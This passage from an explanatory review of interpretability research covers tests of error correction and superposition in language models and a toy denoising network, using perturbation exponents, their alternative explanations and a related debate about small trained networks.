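The sweep from 0° to 90° includes the mixture of $d_1$ and $d_2$ but not the mixture of $d_1$ and $-d_2$. By the same algebra, if the response is purely quadratic and the responses to two equally sensitive directions have a cosine of −0.1, the tested mixture needs a 5% larger perturbation, as if $p$ were about 2.4. To explain the average over 318 pairs, the responses would have to be negatively aligned in most of them. There is no obvious reason for that, and the controls show no sign of it. Sweeping the full circle would show whether negative alignment is the cause, because a quadratic response would give $p$ above 2 in one quarter and below 2 in the next.

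### A toy network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested a small artificial network that removes noise from its input. Each input has two active features plus Gaussian noise. The network has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, so it has to process them in superposition. Its weights are random and fixed, and the researchers tuned only two scaling factors and how many weights are zero.

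True feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, with the highest values for the most tightly packed features. In one example with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3 along two pure directions, and at 4.70 along an even mixture of them. As the directions rotated away from the true features, the exponent fell toward 2. At a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, it was between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the values for contrastive directions in language models.

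The researchers infer that the exponents in language models are probably lower bounds, since contrastive directions match the real features only imperfectly. This is reasonable, but the size of the adjustment comes entirely from the toy network, and they place little weight on its numbers. The toy network also applies the cube of a hyperbolic tangent, which is very flat near zero, to each neuron. It therefore shows that the test can detect error correction in a network built to have it, but not whether other kinds of network would also give exponents above 2.

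The exponent also describes mixtures of two directions better than mixtures of many. In one example, the fitted value was $p = 2.91$. If the power law held with that exponent and all 8,192 features had equal weights, the plateau would extend about 3.5 times as far along a random direction as along a single feature. In the researchers' plot, it extended only about 1.4 times as far, ending at 5.93. Interference is usually spread over many features, so the response to two-way mixtures may not show how well a network suppresses it.

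### Other ways to get an exponent above 2

An exponent above 2 does not require superposition. Suppose a network has no more features than dimensions, and the feature directions are all at right angles. If each feature's effect on the output grows with the $q$th power of the perturbation along it, and these effects are also at right angles to each other, then the squared L2 response is a sum of $2q$th powers, so $p = 2q$. An exponent of 2.42 requires a $q$ of only 1.21, which is slightly steeper than proportional growth. The 33 contrastive directions could easily be at right angles in models with thousands of dimensions. The counting argument against $p = 2$ starts from the assumption that there are more features than dimensions, so it can't prove that there are.

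One of the two alternatives that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider is that plateaus reflect general learned robustness, perhaps related to broad regions of activation space that pull activations inward. They reply that the contrast between candidate features and controls remains whatever causes the plateaus. This reply is correct but incomplete. A network that simply tolerated every perturbation below a certain overall size would have $p = 2$, however flat its plateaus were. But the commenter's explanation can be extended to cover the new result. Real text varies in gender, wealth and language separately, so a model trained on it might learn a separate tolerance for each. That would count as error correction for particular concepts, without requiring the network to have more features than dimensions.

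The other alternative is that the network maps activations back onto a lower-dimensional surface of real ones. Mixtures might then have less effect because they lie further from the surface than pure directions. If so, $p$ should be higher for concepts that rarely occur together, such as Japanese and Haskell, than for concepts that often do. The wealth and gender pair gives a slight reason for doubt, because texts about poor women are common and the exponent was still 2.40. One pair isn't enough to decide the question, but it could be decided by sorting the existing pairs by how often their concepts occur together.

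The exponent has also not worked as a way to find features. In preliminary experiments that they have not published in detail, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise $p$, and found some with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is hard to check in a language model, because only candidate features are available for comparison.

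Small trained networks, where researchers choose the features, might provide better evidence for computation in superposition, but this evidence has been disputed too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a debate about a network of width 50 that has to compute 100 features. Bhagat and colleagues argued that, with the usual squared-error loss, the trained network mostly exploits a quirk of the task instead of computing in superposition. Training with a fourth-power loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, did produce a network that computes in superposition.
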